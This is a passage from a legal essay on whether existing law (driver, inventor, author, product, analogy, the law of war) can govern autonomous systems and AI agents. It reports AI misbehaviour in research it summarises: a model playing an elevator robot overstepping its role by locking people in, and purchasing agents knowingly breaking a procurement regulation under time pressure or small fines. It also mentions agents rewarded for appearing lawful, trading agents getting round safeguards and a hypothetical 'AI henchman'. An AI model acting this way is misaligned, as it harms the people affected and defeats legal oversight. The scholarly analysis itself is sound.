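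This helped Google only to a limited extent. The brake standard required a "foot control", which the self-driving system could not use. NHTSA refused to disregard those words, although it accepted Google's point that the system could apply the brakes electronically. It also refused to broaden a rule about switching headlamp beams with the "driver's hand or foot". But it was willing to be flexible about a rule that the brake must be "depressed" before the car leaves park, because that rule did not specify a foot.

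Even where a computer could count as the driver, NHTSA often had no way to check compliance. For example, warning lights must be visible to the driver, but the agency had no test for what is visible to a computer. Another test depended on the position of the driver's eyes, which a computer does not have.

Ten years later, in June 2026, the agency proposed to drop the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in cars that no human will ever drive. These cars would still have to stop within the same distances (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*). The old requirement applies until a final rule takes effect, though manufacturers can ask for exemptions (Sidley, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

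According to NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), the agency asked for comments on such barriers in 2018 and 2019, and in 2022 it revised the standards that protect people in a crash. It has also proposed amending rules where interpretation had already worked. In a 2016 letter, it let Google put the tyre information label on the left of the car, although the rule said "driver's side". The National Law Review reports a proposal to write "left side" into the rule for cars without manual controls. The letter covered only the design Google had described, while an amendment would cover every manufacturer's. In Britain, Parliament passed a statute for self-driving cars, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

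### "Inventor" and "author"

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has spent years asking courts to recognise machines as inventors and authors. In 2018 he filed two British patent applications that named his AI system DABUS as the inventor, and claimed the patents for himself because he owned DABUS. The UK Intellectual Property Office treated the applications as withdrawn, according to Bird & Bird's *UK Supreme Court rules that AI systems cannot be named*.

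IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) quotes the Patents Act 1977, which defines the inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention". A reading that favours Thaler would count whatever devised the invention as its deviser, just as whatever drives a car is its driver. An Australian judge accepted a similar argument in 2021, under an Act that did not define "inventor". He pointed out that words of this form, such as "dishwasher", often describe machines. An appeal court overturned his decision the next year.

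All five UK Supreme Court judges rejected Thaler's case in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). Lord Kitchin, who gave the judgment, began with the ordinary meaning of "inventor", which Conventus Law reports as "a person who devises a new and non-obvious product or process". The rest of the Act supported this reading, the court explained, because anyone else who wants the patent must claim it through the inventor, and DABUS could not own a right or pass one on. Thaler also argued that he owned whatever DABUS devised because he owned DABUS, much as the owner of a tree owns its fruit. The judges replied that this principle applies to physical property and not to inventions.

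*The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (NIPC Law, 2023) quotes Lord Kitchin agreeing that the appeal was not about whether "inventor" ought to have a wider meaning. He also thought the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor himself, using DABUS as a sophisticated tool. Thaler lost because he insisted that no person had done the inventing. The case therefore does not refute the first premise, which is about acts that people do through machines.

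Thaler also lost in the United States. Congress defines an inventor as an "individual", and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) a federal appeals court held that the word means a human being.

Thaler had better prospects with the word "author", because the US Copyright Act does not define it. In 2019 he applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he listed another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as the copyright owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human had made the picture.

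The Office had no definition to rely on, so it looked at the surrounding provisions. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) lists the provisions on how long copyright lasts, how owners transfer it and who inherits it. A machine has no heirs, for example, and it has no life from which to measure the usual term for an individual's work, which is the author's life plus 70 years.

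Thaler's best reply was that American law already treats companies as authors, since an employer "is considered the author" of a manual that an employee writes at work. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., answered in 2025 that Congress had chosen the word "considered" because the employer had not really written anything. On this view, Congress can treat a non-human as an author, but it has to do so expressly.

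The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 without giving reasons (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026), and it can still consider the question in a later case. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), people on both sides had asked the Court for guidance on works made largely with AI. Thaler's case was poorly suited to providing it because he refused to claim any creative role. Most people who use an image generator at least write a prompt, and his case does not settle how much more they must do to claim copyright.

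Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 is an example of how a legislature can deal with works that have no human author. Under the Act, a computer-generated work can have copyright, and the law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it as its author. The copyright therefore goes to a person rather than a machine. Parliament wrote this rule decades before today's image generators existed.

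### "Product"

Whether software counts as a product can decide whether injured people have to prove carelessness. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products and defines a product as "any goods or electricity". A robot is plainly goods, but a downloaded program is harder to classify. A company can make and sell a program with a dangerous defect, just as it can with physical goods. But "goods" usually means things that people can touch, and Parliament named electricity separately, which suggests that it did not expect "goods" to include everything a company can sell.

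English judges have tended to take the narrower view of "goods" in other statutes. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), a council lost money because of an error in a computer program. Sir Iain Glidewell, in the Court of Appeal, thought a disk with a program on it counted as goods but the program by itself did not. This fits with the UKJT's view that the 1987 Act probably leaves out software supplied on its own. The EU avoided the problem by expressly including software in its new Product Liability Directive.

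The distinction could produce odd results in the delivery robot case, because the same defect and injury could be treated differently depending on how the driving model was supplied. If the manufacturer installed the model before selling the robot, the cyclist could argue that the whole robot was a defective product. If the courier firm downloaded the model afterwards, the developer would argue that it had never supplied any goods.

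In the United States, product liability is largely judge-made, so judges in many states are not bound by a statutory definition of a product. They have still been reluctant to treat information as one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as intended might be one.

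*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised this question about chatbots. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued Character Technologies, which argued that product liability did not apply because its app was a service and the conversations were ideas and expression.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to continue. She held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas or expression in it. Garcia still had to prove that the app was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

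Her distinction works well for age checks, but it would be harder to apply to a chatbot that encourages someone to harm himself. The encouragement is expression, but it comes from how the developer trained the model, which looks like design. Courts will have to decide whether to treat it as expression or design before they can say how far *Garcia* extends.

### Where judges stop

Judges and officials seem most willing to extend the name of a job to a machine when the machine does that job and a company is still responsible for it. Google would have had to certify its car's safety whether NHTSA treated the computer or a passenger as the driver. Thaler, by contrast, wanted ownership to start with a machine, in a system where only legal persons can own things.

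The words around the disputed one often matter more than the word itself. NHTSA could read "driver" to cover a machine but could not do the same with "foot control", and the American judges found their best evidence about "author" in the rules on death and inheritance. It also matters who wrote the definition. Conway could extend "product" because Florida's rule came mostly from earlier judges, whereas an English judge has to apply Parliament's definition, "any goods or electricity".

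Defenders of existing law can reply that a court still settles the law when it refuses to extend a statute to machines. This is a good reply in the case of Thaler. Companies now know that they must name a human inventor to get a patent, and that if an invention has no human inventor, the public can use it without paying a patent holder. Whether to grant monopolies over machine-made inventions is a choice about who should benefit, and elected politicians are better placed than judges to make it.

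The reply is weaker for the brake pedal. NHTSA could see in 2016 that a pedal might be useless in a car that nobody could drive, but it took ten years to propose a change. Exemptions reduced the burden of waiting but did not remove it. The reply is weaker still for software under the 1987 Act, because a narrow reading harms the person the robot injured. She can still sue in negligence, but she would have to prove carelessness, which the Act was supposed to make unnecessary.

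A court's refusal to stretch a statute's words should not automatically count as a success for existing law, because the first premise is that existing words cover what people do through machines. A court that refuses has found that they do not, at least in that case. A defender of existing law can still say that it gave a clear answer, but that is a much smaller claim, since every dismissal is an answer of some kind.

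## Whether machines can follow laws written in ordinary language

Most defenders of existing law have liability in mind. If a delivery robot injures a cyclist, a court applies the law to the courier firm and the developer, and the prospect of paying damages gives both a reason to be careful. Law can also govern a machine more directly, if engineers give it the legal rules and build it to obey them. A self-driving car needs some version of the traffic rules to drive lawfully, but those rules are full of words such as "safe" and "reasonable", which legislators expected human drivers to interpret on the road.

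### Keeping a safe distance

German drivers must generally stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. A learner driver understands this without any mathematics, but a conventional program cannot use it until somebody settles how far is far enough. *SanDRA* (2025), a paper on decision-making in automated vehicles, uses a formula that amounts to this:

safe distance = v²/2a − u²/2b + vt

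Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, a and b are their respective maximum braking rates, and t is the car's reaction time. The formula takes the distance the car needs to brake, subtracts the distance the other vehicle covers while braking, and adds the distance the car travels before its brakes come on.

Suppose a car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), both can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the car reacts in half a second. Their braking distances are equal, so the safe distance is the 15 metres the car travels before it starts to brake. If the car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, the safe distance rises to about 34 metres. German drivers learn to leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which would be 54 metres. The traffic rule contains none of these figures, so the engineer who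 chooses them is deciding what the law requires of the car.

The next step is to write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds over time. The rule then requires the gap to exceed the safe distance at every moment when a vehicle is ahead. This version drops the word "generally", which a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms into Formal Representations* (2023) uses as an example of legal vagueness. Nobody can list all the exceptions the word allows, so somebody has to decide case by case. For example, a careful driver loses her safe distance for a few seconds whenever another car cuts in front of her. Engineers can add exceptions for that and for queues moving off at a green light, but they will miss others.

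Even the simple parts of a rule depend on unstated assumptions. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) describes a method in which a language model turns traffic rules into logic. To translate a rule about solid white lines, the model had to supply background information, including that such a line separates opposing traffic. That is often true, but near many junctions a solid line separates lanes going the same way.

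Translation also lets engineers combine formal versions of several rules to find out where they conflict, according to *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata* (2022). *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports that Rizaldi and Althoff used a theorem prover to check the safe-distance condition. Such a proof can show that a car will stop in time if the assumptions about brakes and reactions hold, but not that a judge would accept those assumptions as a reading of the law.

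### Hildebrandt on text and code

Mireille Hildebrandt, who studies law and technology at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks that translating law into code also takes away people's chance to argue. People can read a legal text in more than one way, so anyone an official rules against can claim that the official misread it. An independent court must then choose a reading and give reasons. In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt (2020) points out that a programmer has to choose a reading before any dispute arises. The program then keeps applying that reading to situations nobody foresaw, which she calls "freezing the future".

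One of Hildebrandt's examples is software that stops welfare payments whenever a claimant's estimated likelihood of fraud passes a threshold someone set in advance. The program interprets the rule and enforces it in the same step, so a claimant with an unusual but honest explanation has no way to present it to the program. Hildebrandt accepts that the claimant could still go to court. But if many people did, the system would no longer save money, and she expects governments to respond by restricting appeals.

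Her argument is strongest where the program's output is itself the official decision, as with welfare payments. It applies less well to cars, because a German judge does not have to accept an engineer's formula and can still ask after a crash whether the gap was large enough in the circumstances. An injured person can therefore make every argument the text of the law allows, but only after being injured.

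Some logic programs can also offer more than one answer to a legal question. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) presents a program that can reach several permissible conclusions about who should get a school place and justify each in ordinary language for a human to consider. This could help an official who has a week to decide, but an autonomous car that may need to brake has to settle on one conclusion immediately.

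### Models that read the rule

When Hildebrandt wrote, giving a machine a legal rule still meant translating it into code. A developer can now give a language model the text of the German rule, including the word "generally", and ask whether a particular gap was acceptable after a lorry cut in. The developer doesn't need to list the exceptions beforehand. The rule still needs interpreting, but the model now does this when it acts.

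Machines can apply laws written in ordinary language in surprising ways. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 played a robot that operated an elevator and had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. A couple who seemed not to know about a deadly virus outbreak asked for the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their own safety, then later let them out on the grounds that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

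To measure how much models disagree about written rules, the researchers took 56 principles that the AI company Anthropic had published for its chatbot Claude and reworded each as a duty, such as "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five openly available models then judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one on equality and one on desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85 per cent of conversations.

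A four-to-one split counts as disagreement in these figures, and the rules are vaguer than most statutes. Human judges also disagree, but the three-to-two vote in *Donoghue* set a precedent that lower courts had to follow. The usual ways of training models on written principles include nothing like an appeal court. (Cuéllar, the former California judge who called the common law a backstop, co-wrote the study.) All five models tended to read the rules broadly, while the volunteers who judged the robot dog mostly kept to the literal wording.

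### Borrowing the courts' remedies

He and colleagues tried two remedies from American law. Judges use canons of interpretation, rules of thumb for reading statutes. The researchers wrote twelve instructions based on such canons and on the wider choice between reading a law for its words and reading it for its purpose. They tested the instructions one at a time on the five rules that had divided the models most, telling all five models to follow the same one. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. But how much the instructions helped depended on the rule, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

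The other remedy was to rewrite the rule, as a legislature or agency does when a text causes problems. One model stood in for twelve interpreters by judging conversations under each of the twelve instructions, while a smaller model proposed new wordings. The researchers scored disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all twelve judgments agree and 1 when they split evenly. An eleven-to-one split scores about 0.41. The table gives average scores over 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

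| Original duty, shortened | Revised duty, shortened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, family and property rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
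| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and the researchers chose revisions that most of them thought kept the meaning. But the first revision turns a duty to oppose torture into a duty not to condone it. A soup recipe, for example, neither opposes nor condones torture, so it complies with the new rule. Much of the new agreement probably comes from rules that now require nothing of most conversations. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the result the rule's author intended. A bad law could also produce near-perfect agreement, such as one requiring every car to stay exactly 20 metres behind the one in front.

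### Law-following AI

If models can read the law, legislators could require developers to build AI agents that obey it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for high-stakes work, above all in government. Such an agent would serve its user loyally but refuse illegal orders. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that helps its user. A henchman might look law-abiding most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police.

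In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a US president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival. Liability is a weak safeguard here because legal immunities often protect governments and their officials. The paper therefore proposes that agencies be required to show that an agent follows the law before they deploy it. It is less certain about what the rule should be for private companies.

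They also prefer law to the ethical limits that developers now choose for their models. Laws passed by an elected legislature have more legitimacy than the views of a company's staff, and courts can settle disputes about what a law means.

The proposal only partly supports the view that existing law can deal with autonomous systems. The agents would obey statutes already in force, which fits the premise that general legal words can cover machines. But the proposal would also have the law place duties on the agents themselves, without making them legal persons. This would require new law, and the proposal describes it as a significant change.

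Legal rules can also conflict. Suppose roadworks narrow the pavement, a local law bans delivery robots from the road, and a wheelchair user is coming the other way. If the robot obeys the ban, it blocks her path. A human courier would briefly step into the road, and nobody would object. O'Keefe and colleagues allow for this by not requiring perfect obedience. They give more weight to laws against murder than to laws against jaywalking, and think an agent should perhaps sometimes take a legal risk. But somebody would have to decide which laws count and how much risk is acceptable, which they leave to future research.

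An agent also needs a way to deal with unclear law. If it relied on its own reading, it might act on a very unorthodox one. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but the prediction would have to exclude its chances of bribing the judge or hiding the evidence. Many rules that bind governments never reach a court. And if every agent followed the courts, a single trial judge could change how they all behave with one ruling. One proposal is to give such cases to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

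Machines that obeyed the law perfectly might still cause harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, large numbers of trading agents could learn to get around safeguards that regulators designed to stop human traders from manipulating markets.

### Reading a rule and obeying it

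*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called machines that work properly "embodiments of law". This is true of a program that sorts parcels by postcode, which cannot disregard its rule. A language model, however, receives a legal rule as text, alongside a user's request that may conflict with it.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up twelve models as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company and asked each to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A regulation on purchases over $1,000 favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took a week to deliver, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and took two days.

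When the instructions stated that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the instructions also said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still complied every time, but compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 34 per cent. It returned to 100 per cent when the fine was large and an audit likely. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

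Overall compliance ranged from 43.5 per cent for the worst model to 89.5 per cent for the best. These averages exaggerate how often the models broke the law, because they include trials in which the instructions described the rule as "not mandatory", so choosing the cheap supplier was legal. The drop in compliance caused by the small fine is better evidence of lawbreaking, since the instructions in those trials still used the word "requires".

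Deadlines had the largest effect. When the rule was worded neutrally, the fine was small and the user was in a hurry, no model complied more than 9 per cent of the time. The researchers then added an instruction to obey all applicable laws whatever the user asked. Compliance rose to 100 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, but none of the other models exceeded 45 per cent and three stayed at zero.

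In 96 per cent of the 6,743 violations that the researchers classified, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning and recommended an uncertified supplier anyway, so poor reading does not explain most of the violations. Most of the models were openly available, and none were among the strongest systems of 2026, so the percentages may not hold for those systems. The study also did not compare the models with human purchasing staff, and people also break rules when they are in a hurry.

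*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) suggests that one cause is developers rewarding agents for finishing a task whether or not they followed the rules. Better test scores might not solve the problem. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, warns that unless someone can verify that agents obey the law, a legal requirement may reward them for appearing lawful. Okamoto and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by setting their test in an ordinary workplace chat, where a model was less likely to recognise it as a test.

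Such results could also help the cyclist prove breach in a negligence claim. If the courier firm's only precaution was a written instruction telling the robot to stay on the pavement, her lawyers could use published tests to argue that a careful firm would have known this was not enough. They could also point out that the firm did not take precautions that Okamoto and colleagues recommend, such as checking each of an agent's decisions or sending urgent requests to a human.

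## Reasoning by analogy and where it misleads

The second premise of the existing-law argument is that courts can extend an old rule by analogy when no rule fits. *Donoghue* and *Grant* show that this can work, but both were about shop-bought goods with a hidden defect, whereas an autonomous system resembles many older things at once. In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reviewed the literature on AI metaphors and catalogued 55 of them, including a brain, a tool, an animal and a weapon. He sorted them into five groups by whether they describe what AI is, how it operates, how people relate to it, what function it serves or what effects it has. The choice of metaphor can influence policy, because somebody who thinks of AI as a weapon will probably look to arms control and somebody who thinks of it as a tool to product safety.

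### The steps of a legal analogy

A lawyer who argues by analogy points out features that a new case shares with an old one, states a principle that explains why those features justified the old result, and concludes that the new case should be decided the same way. In *Grant*, the feature shared with *Donoghue* was a hidden defect that reached the consumer unchanged. The principle was that manufacturers must take care where consumers have no real chance to protect themselves.

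Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor, described how judges reason by analogy in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). A judge sees that two cases are similar, states the rule behind the first and applies it to the second. Levi thought the rule changes as judges apply it, because each case they accept as similar alters the class of cases the rule covers. His main example was the exception for goods dangerous in themselves, which Stevenson's lawyers tried to keep narrow in *Donoghue*. Nineteenth-century judges put loaded guns and mislabelled poison in this class and argued about lamps and scaffolds. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court found for a driver whose car had a defective wheel. By then the class included almost anything that would be dangerous if badly made.

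Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, argued in *On Analogical Reasoning* (1993) that analogy helps judges who disagree about fundamentals. Two judges might both compare a delivery robot to a defective car and want its developer to pay, one because developers can prevent accidents most cheaply and the other because they profit from the robots. The judges can decide the case without settling that disagreement. But because nobody examines the deeper reasons, a bad precedent can spread.

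Grant Lamond, a legal philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes analogy from binding precedent. An analogy only gives a judge a reason for a result. That reason may be strong or weak, and other reasons can outweigh it. A judge could accept that a robot is somewhat like an employee and still refuse to apply the rules on employees.

Larry Alexander of the University of San Diego, the best-known sceptic, denies that lawyers have any special method of reasoning by analogy. Any two things share countless features. A delivery robot and a Labrador both weigh less than a car and both use the pavement, but nothing follows from this until somebody supplies a principle that determines which features matter. A judge who has that principle can apply it directly to the robot, without comparing it to the Labrador. Alexander concludes that judges who think they are using analogy are either applying a rule they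 have not stated or making an ordinary moral judgement.

Frederick Schauer and the psychologist Barbara Spellman reply that experienced lawyers often recognise an important similarity before they can state the principle behind it, much as a chess master recognises a promising position. This may be true of contract disputes, but judges have decided hardly any cases about autonomous systems and so have little experience to draw on.

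A better reply is that old decisions limit which principles a judge may use. Before adopting the principle that whoever profits from an activity should pay for its accidents, she would have to explain the many cases in which a profitable business took proper care and did not have to pay. Alexander still seems right that resemblance alone does not decide a case. Testing a comparison means asking why the old rule existed and whether that reason holds for the new system.

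### Five comparisons for the delivery robot

The table applies five comparisons to the delivery robot case, roughly as English law would treat the older thing.

| Comparison | Who would pay the cyclist | What she would have to prove | What the comparison gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The developer or the robot's manufacturer | A defect that caused her injury, or carelessness if the developer supplied only software | Most products do not choose what to do after they leave the factory |
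| Employee | The courier firm | A wrong by the robot in the course of its work | A robot cannot commit a legal wrong or answer for one |
| Animal | The courier firm, as keeper | That the firm knew such robots behave dangerously in certain circumstances | Nobody designed the animal, but the developer designed the driving model |
| Child | The courier firm, as supervisor | Careless supervision | Children need some freedom in order to grow up, and robots do not |
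| Independent contractor | The contractor, and usually not the firm that hired it | Carelessness by the contractor | No contractor exists for her to sue |

The cyclist would probably like the animal comparison best. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), several horses took fright at night, for reasons never discovered. They broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with Mr Mirvahedy's car. The owners had fenced the field properly and were not careless, but the House of Lords held them liable, by three votes to two, because the owners knew that horses behave this way when they panic. A similar rule for robots would spare the cyclist having to explain why the robot in her case took the road.

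However, the horses' owners were liable under the Animals Act 1971, which replaced the older common-law rules on strict liability for animals. English judges rarely extend a statute to things outside its words. Lord Bingham said that an Act applying to dogs could not be interpreted to cover cats, and a robot is even less like an animal than a cat is like a dog. A judge who wanted to hold a robot's owner liable in the same way would have to create a new common-law rule. The reason for holding animal owners liable also applies only partly to robots. Owners pay for the damage their horses cause because nobody else could sensibly pay, since horses, unlike robots, have no manufacturer.

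The law on children offers an even closer case. In *Carmarthenshire County Council v Lewis* (1955), a boy of about four got out of his nursery school and onto the road. A lorry driver swerved to avoid him and died in the crash. The House of Lords held the council liable to the driver's widow, because a careful school would have made it harder for a small child to get out and the council could not explain how he had. The cyclist could argue that the courier firm likewise had to keep its robot off the road. But courts judge parents and teachers leniently in some ways, because children have to learn to go about alone. A firm that sends out robots for profit does not deserve the same leniency.

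A human courier who took the road to save time would still have been doing his job, so the firm would have to pay if he was careless. This makes the employee comparison attractive, but the UKJT rejects vicarious liability for an AI system's own acts because the system has no legal personality. The independent contractor comparison is worse for the cyclist. It would relieve the courier firm of liability for the robot's mistakes, and there would be no contractor to sue instead.

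### Weapon or combatant

The fullest argument that analogy fails for autonomous systems comes from the law of war. An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets by itself once switched on. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof, 2018) gives the example of Israel's Harpy, which flies over an area, finds enemy radar transmitters and destroys them.

Lawyers usually compare these systems either to weapons or to combatants, and different rules apply to each. A weapon's design and effects determine whether it is lawful. States have banned lasers designed to blind people, for example, and they must review each new weapon before using it. A combatant is a person who can act lawfully or unlawfully, so the law relies on training combatants and punishing those who commit crimes.

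Crootof argues that whether an autonomous system is lawful in war depends on whether it is compared to a weapon or to a combatant. The parties to a war must distinguish soldiers from civilians. A weapon satisfies this rule if people can aim it at lawful targets, which is possible with an autonomous system, especially where there are no civilians nearby. A combatant must be able to tell soldiers from civilians himself, which Crootof thought no system of the time could do, so a system treated as a combatant would be unlawful.

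Both sides in the debate switch between comparing autonomous systems to weapons and comparing them to soldiers. Campaigners for a ban describe robots that cannot feel mercy, as if they were soldiers, and then cite successful bans on other weapons. Their opponents reply that armies can use these weapons lawfully, but add that robots do not get tired or seek revenge, as soldiers do. Crootof admits that she made the same switch in her earlier work.

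She then shows what each set of rules fails to cover. An official who reviews a weapon assumes that it will not change significantly after approval, but a system that learns in the field may change a great deal. The rules for soldiers do not solve this problem, because armies design their training for people who already have common sense and some basic morality.

Neither comparison settles who is responsible for an accident. If a system unexpectedly destroys a hospital, nobody is guilty of a war crime unless somebody acted intentionally or recklessly. Treating the system as a soldier does not help, because nobody can punish it. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by soldiers under her control. Crootof thinks it would be unjust to apply this rule to a commander who could neither foresee what the system would do nor punish it.

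Crootof considers two less common comparisons, child soldiers and animals. Like autonomous weapons, both act independently and sometimes unpredictably, and they generally cannot form the intention that a war crime requires. But states ban the use of child soldiers in order to protect children, a reason that does not apply to drones. Using child soldiers is also a crime in itself, so the commander is always responsible, whereas using an autonomous weapon is not in itself a crime.

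Animals are the best analogy for autonomous weapons. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. It used its own tanks for the training, so on the battlefield the dogs looked for Soviet tanks, whose smell they recognised. A machine-learning model can fail in much the same way outside the conditions it was trained in. But there is almost no law on animals in war to apply to autonomous weapons. The only mention of animals in armed conflict that Crootof found in the treaties on the law of war is in a ban on attaching booby traps to them.

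Crootof concludes that all four comparisons misdescribe the system. "Weapon" understates its independence. The other three overstate it, because an army can switch the system to human control and an enemy can hack it. All four also suggest a single physical thing, although an autonomous weapon might be a piece of malware or a swarm of drones that share sensors. She therefore wants new rules to supplement the old ones, including standards for training and reviewing these systems. She would also make states strictly liable for the harm their systems cause.

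The misdescription argument proves less than Crootof suggests, because every analogy misdescribes something. Two cases that matched in every respect would need no analogy. Dr Grant won his case about underpants by analogy with a case about a drink, because the difference did not affect the reason for the rule. Crootof's stronger point is that the borrowed rules leave gaps. Dogs resemble autonomous weapons quite well, but the comparison does not help a military lawyer because there is hardly any law about dogs. The hospital problem remains under both main comparisons because it comes from the mental element in war crimes, so a better comparison would not solve it.

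Defenders of existing law can answer Crootof's first example. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer whom she quotes, thinks the best way to regulate any weapon is to insist on strict obedience to the existing law of war. Under the US military's manual, the rule against disproportionate civilian harm binds people, not weapons. If the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians works the same way, it falls on the commander who launches the machine, and nobody has to decide whether the machine is a soldier. This argument is convincing but incomplete, because it doesn't settle how closely the commander should supervise the system or how an official should review a weapon that will keep learning.

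### The treaty talks

In a shorter version of her argument, written for Just Security, Crootof proposed a treaty on "unconventional warfighters" and a new forum for negotiating it. States were holding their talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. She thought this setting encouraged them to treat autonomous systems as ordinary weapons.

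The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block agreement, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A group of government experts will instead draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

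Russia argued at the conference that the existing law of war already governs autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary rules. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, puts the number of countries that wanted binding rules at around 100 and lists Israel among the opponents. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign group's own count, but Jurist describes the 98 more loosely, as states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one.

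The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules.

Some of the states asking for a treaty may want to restrain better-armed rivals, so their number does not prove that existing law is inadequate. But the case for relying on analogy is weaker for weapons than in an English court. When a cyclist sues there, a judge has to decide her claim, and the decision adds to the law. Few disputes about weapons reach an international court. Most of the analogies come from military lawyers and diplomats, and other countries do not have to accept them.

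### Changing the comparison with the question

Crootof grants that the best comparison can change with the legal question, and so partly accepts a reply that would preserve much of reasoning by analogy. A court might treat a self-driving truck as a vehicle when applying the speed limit, but as a driver or an employee when deciding who pays for a collision. NHTSA did something similar in 2016, when it accepted that a computer could be a car's driver but not that it could operate a foot control. The UKJT likewise compares an AI system to a child when discussing causation, and to an ordinary professional tool when discussing whether a radiologist should have used such a system.

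A comparison only has to be right about the features that matter to the question. In the example of the child and the air rifle, the adult is liable because he should have guarded against what the child did. The same reason applies to a firm that should have guarded against its robot entering the road. Robots don't grow up as children do, but that difference doesn't matter here.

But a lawyer who is free to change comparisons can also choose the one that helps her client. Suppose the courier firm compares its robot to an independent contractor, whose mistakes the firm does not have to pay for. The developer compares itself to a driving instructor, who is not liable when a former pupil causes an accident years later. A judge could find each comparison plausible, but together they would leave the cyclist with no one to sue.

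A court can safely borrow a rule from another area of law if the reason for that rule does not depend on other rules the court leaves behind. The law can spare the firm that hires a contractor because the contractor has to pay instead, and it can spare the instructor because the former pupil is liable and must carry insurance. Neither reason holds when a robot takes the place of the contractor or pupil. The rule about the child and the air rifle can be borrowed safely because the reason for it does not depend on other rules in this way.

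This answers much of Crootof's worry about switching, but it weakens the idea that analogy is a method of its own. The resemblance does little more than help the judge find an old rule to consider. She still has to state the reason for that rule and check it against the new facts, as Alexander said she must.

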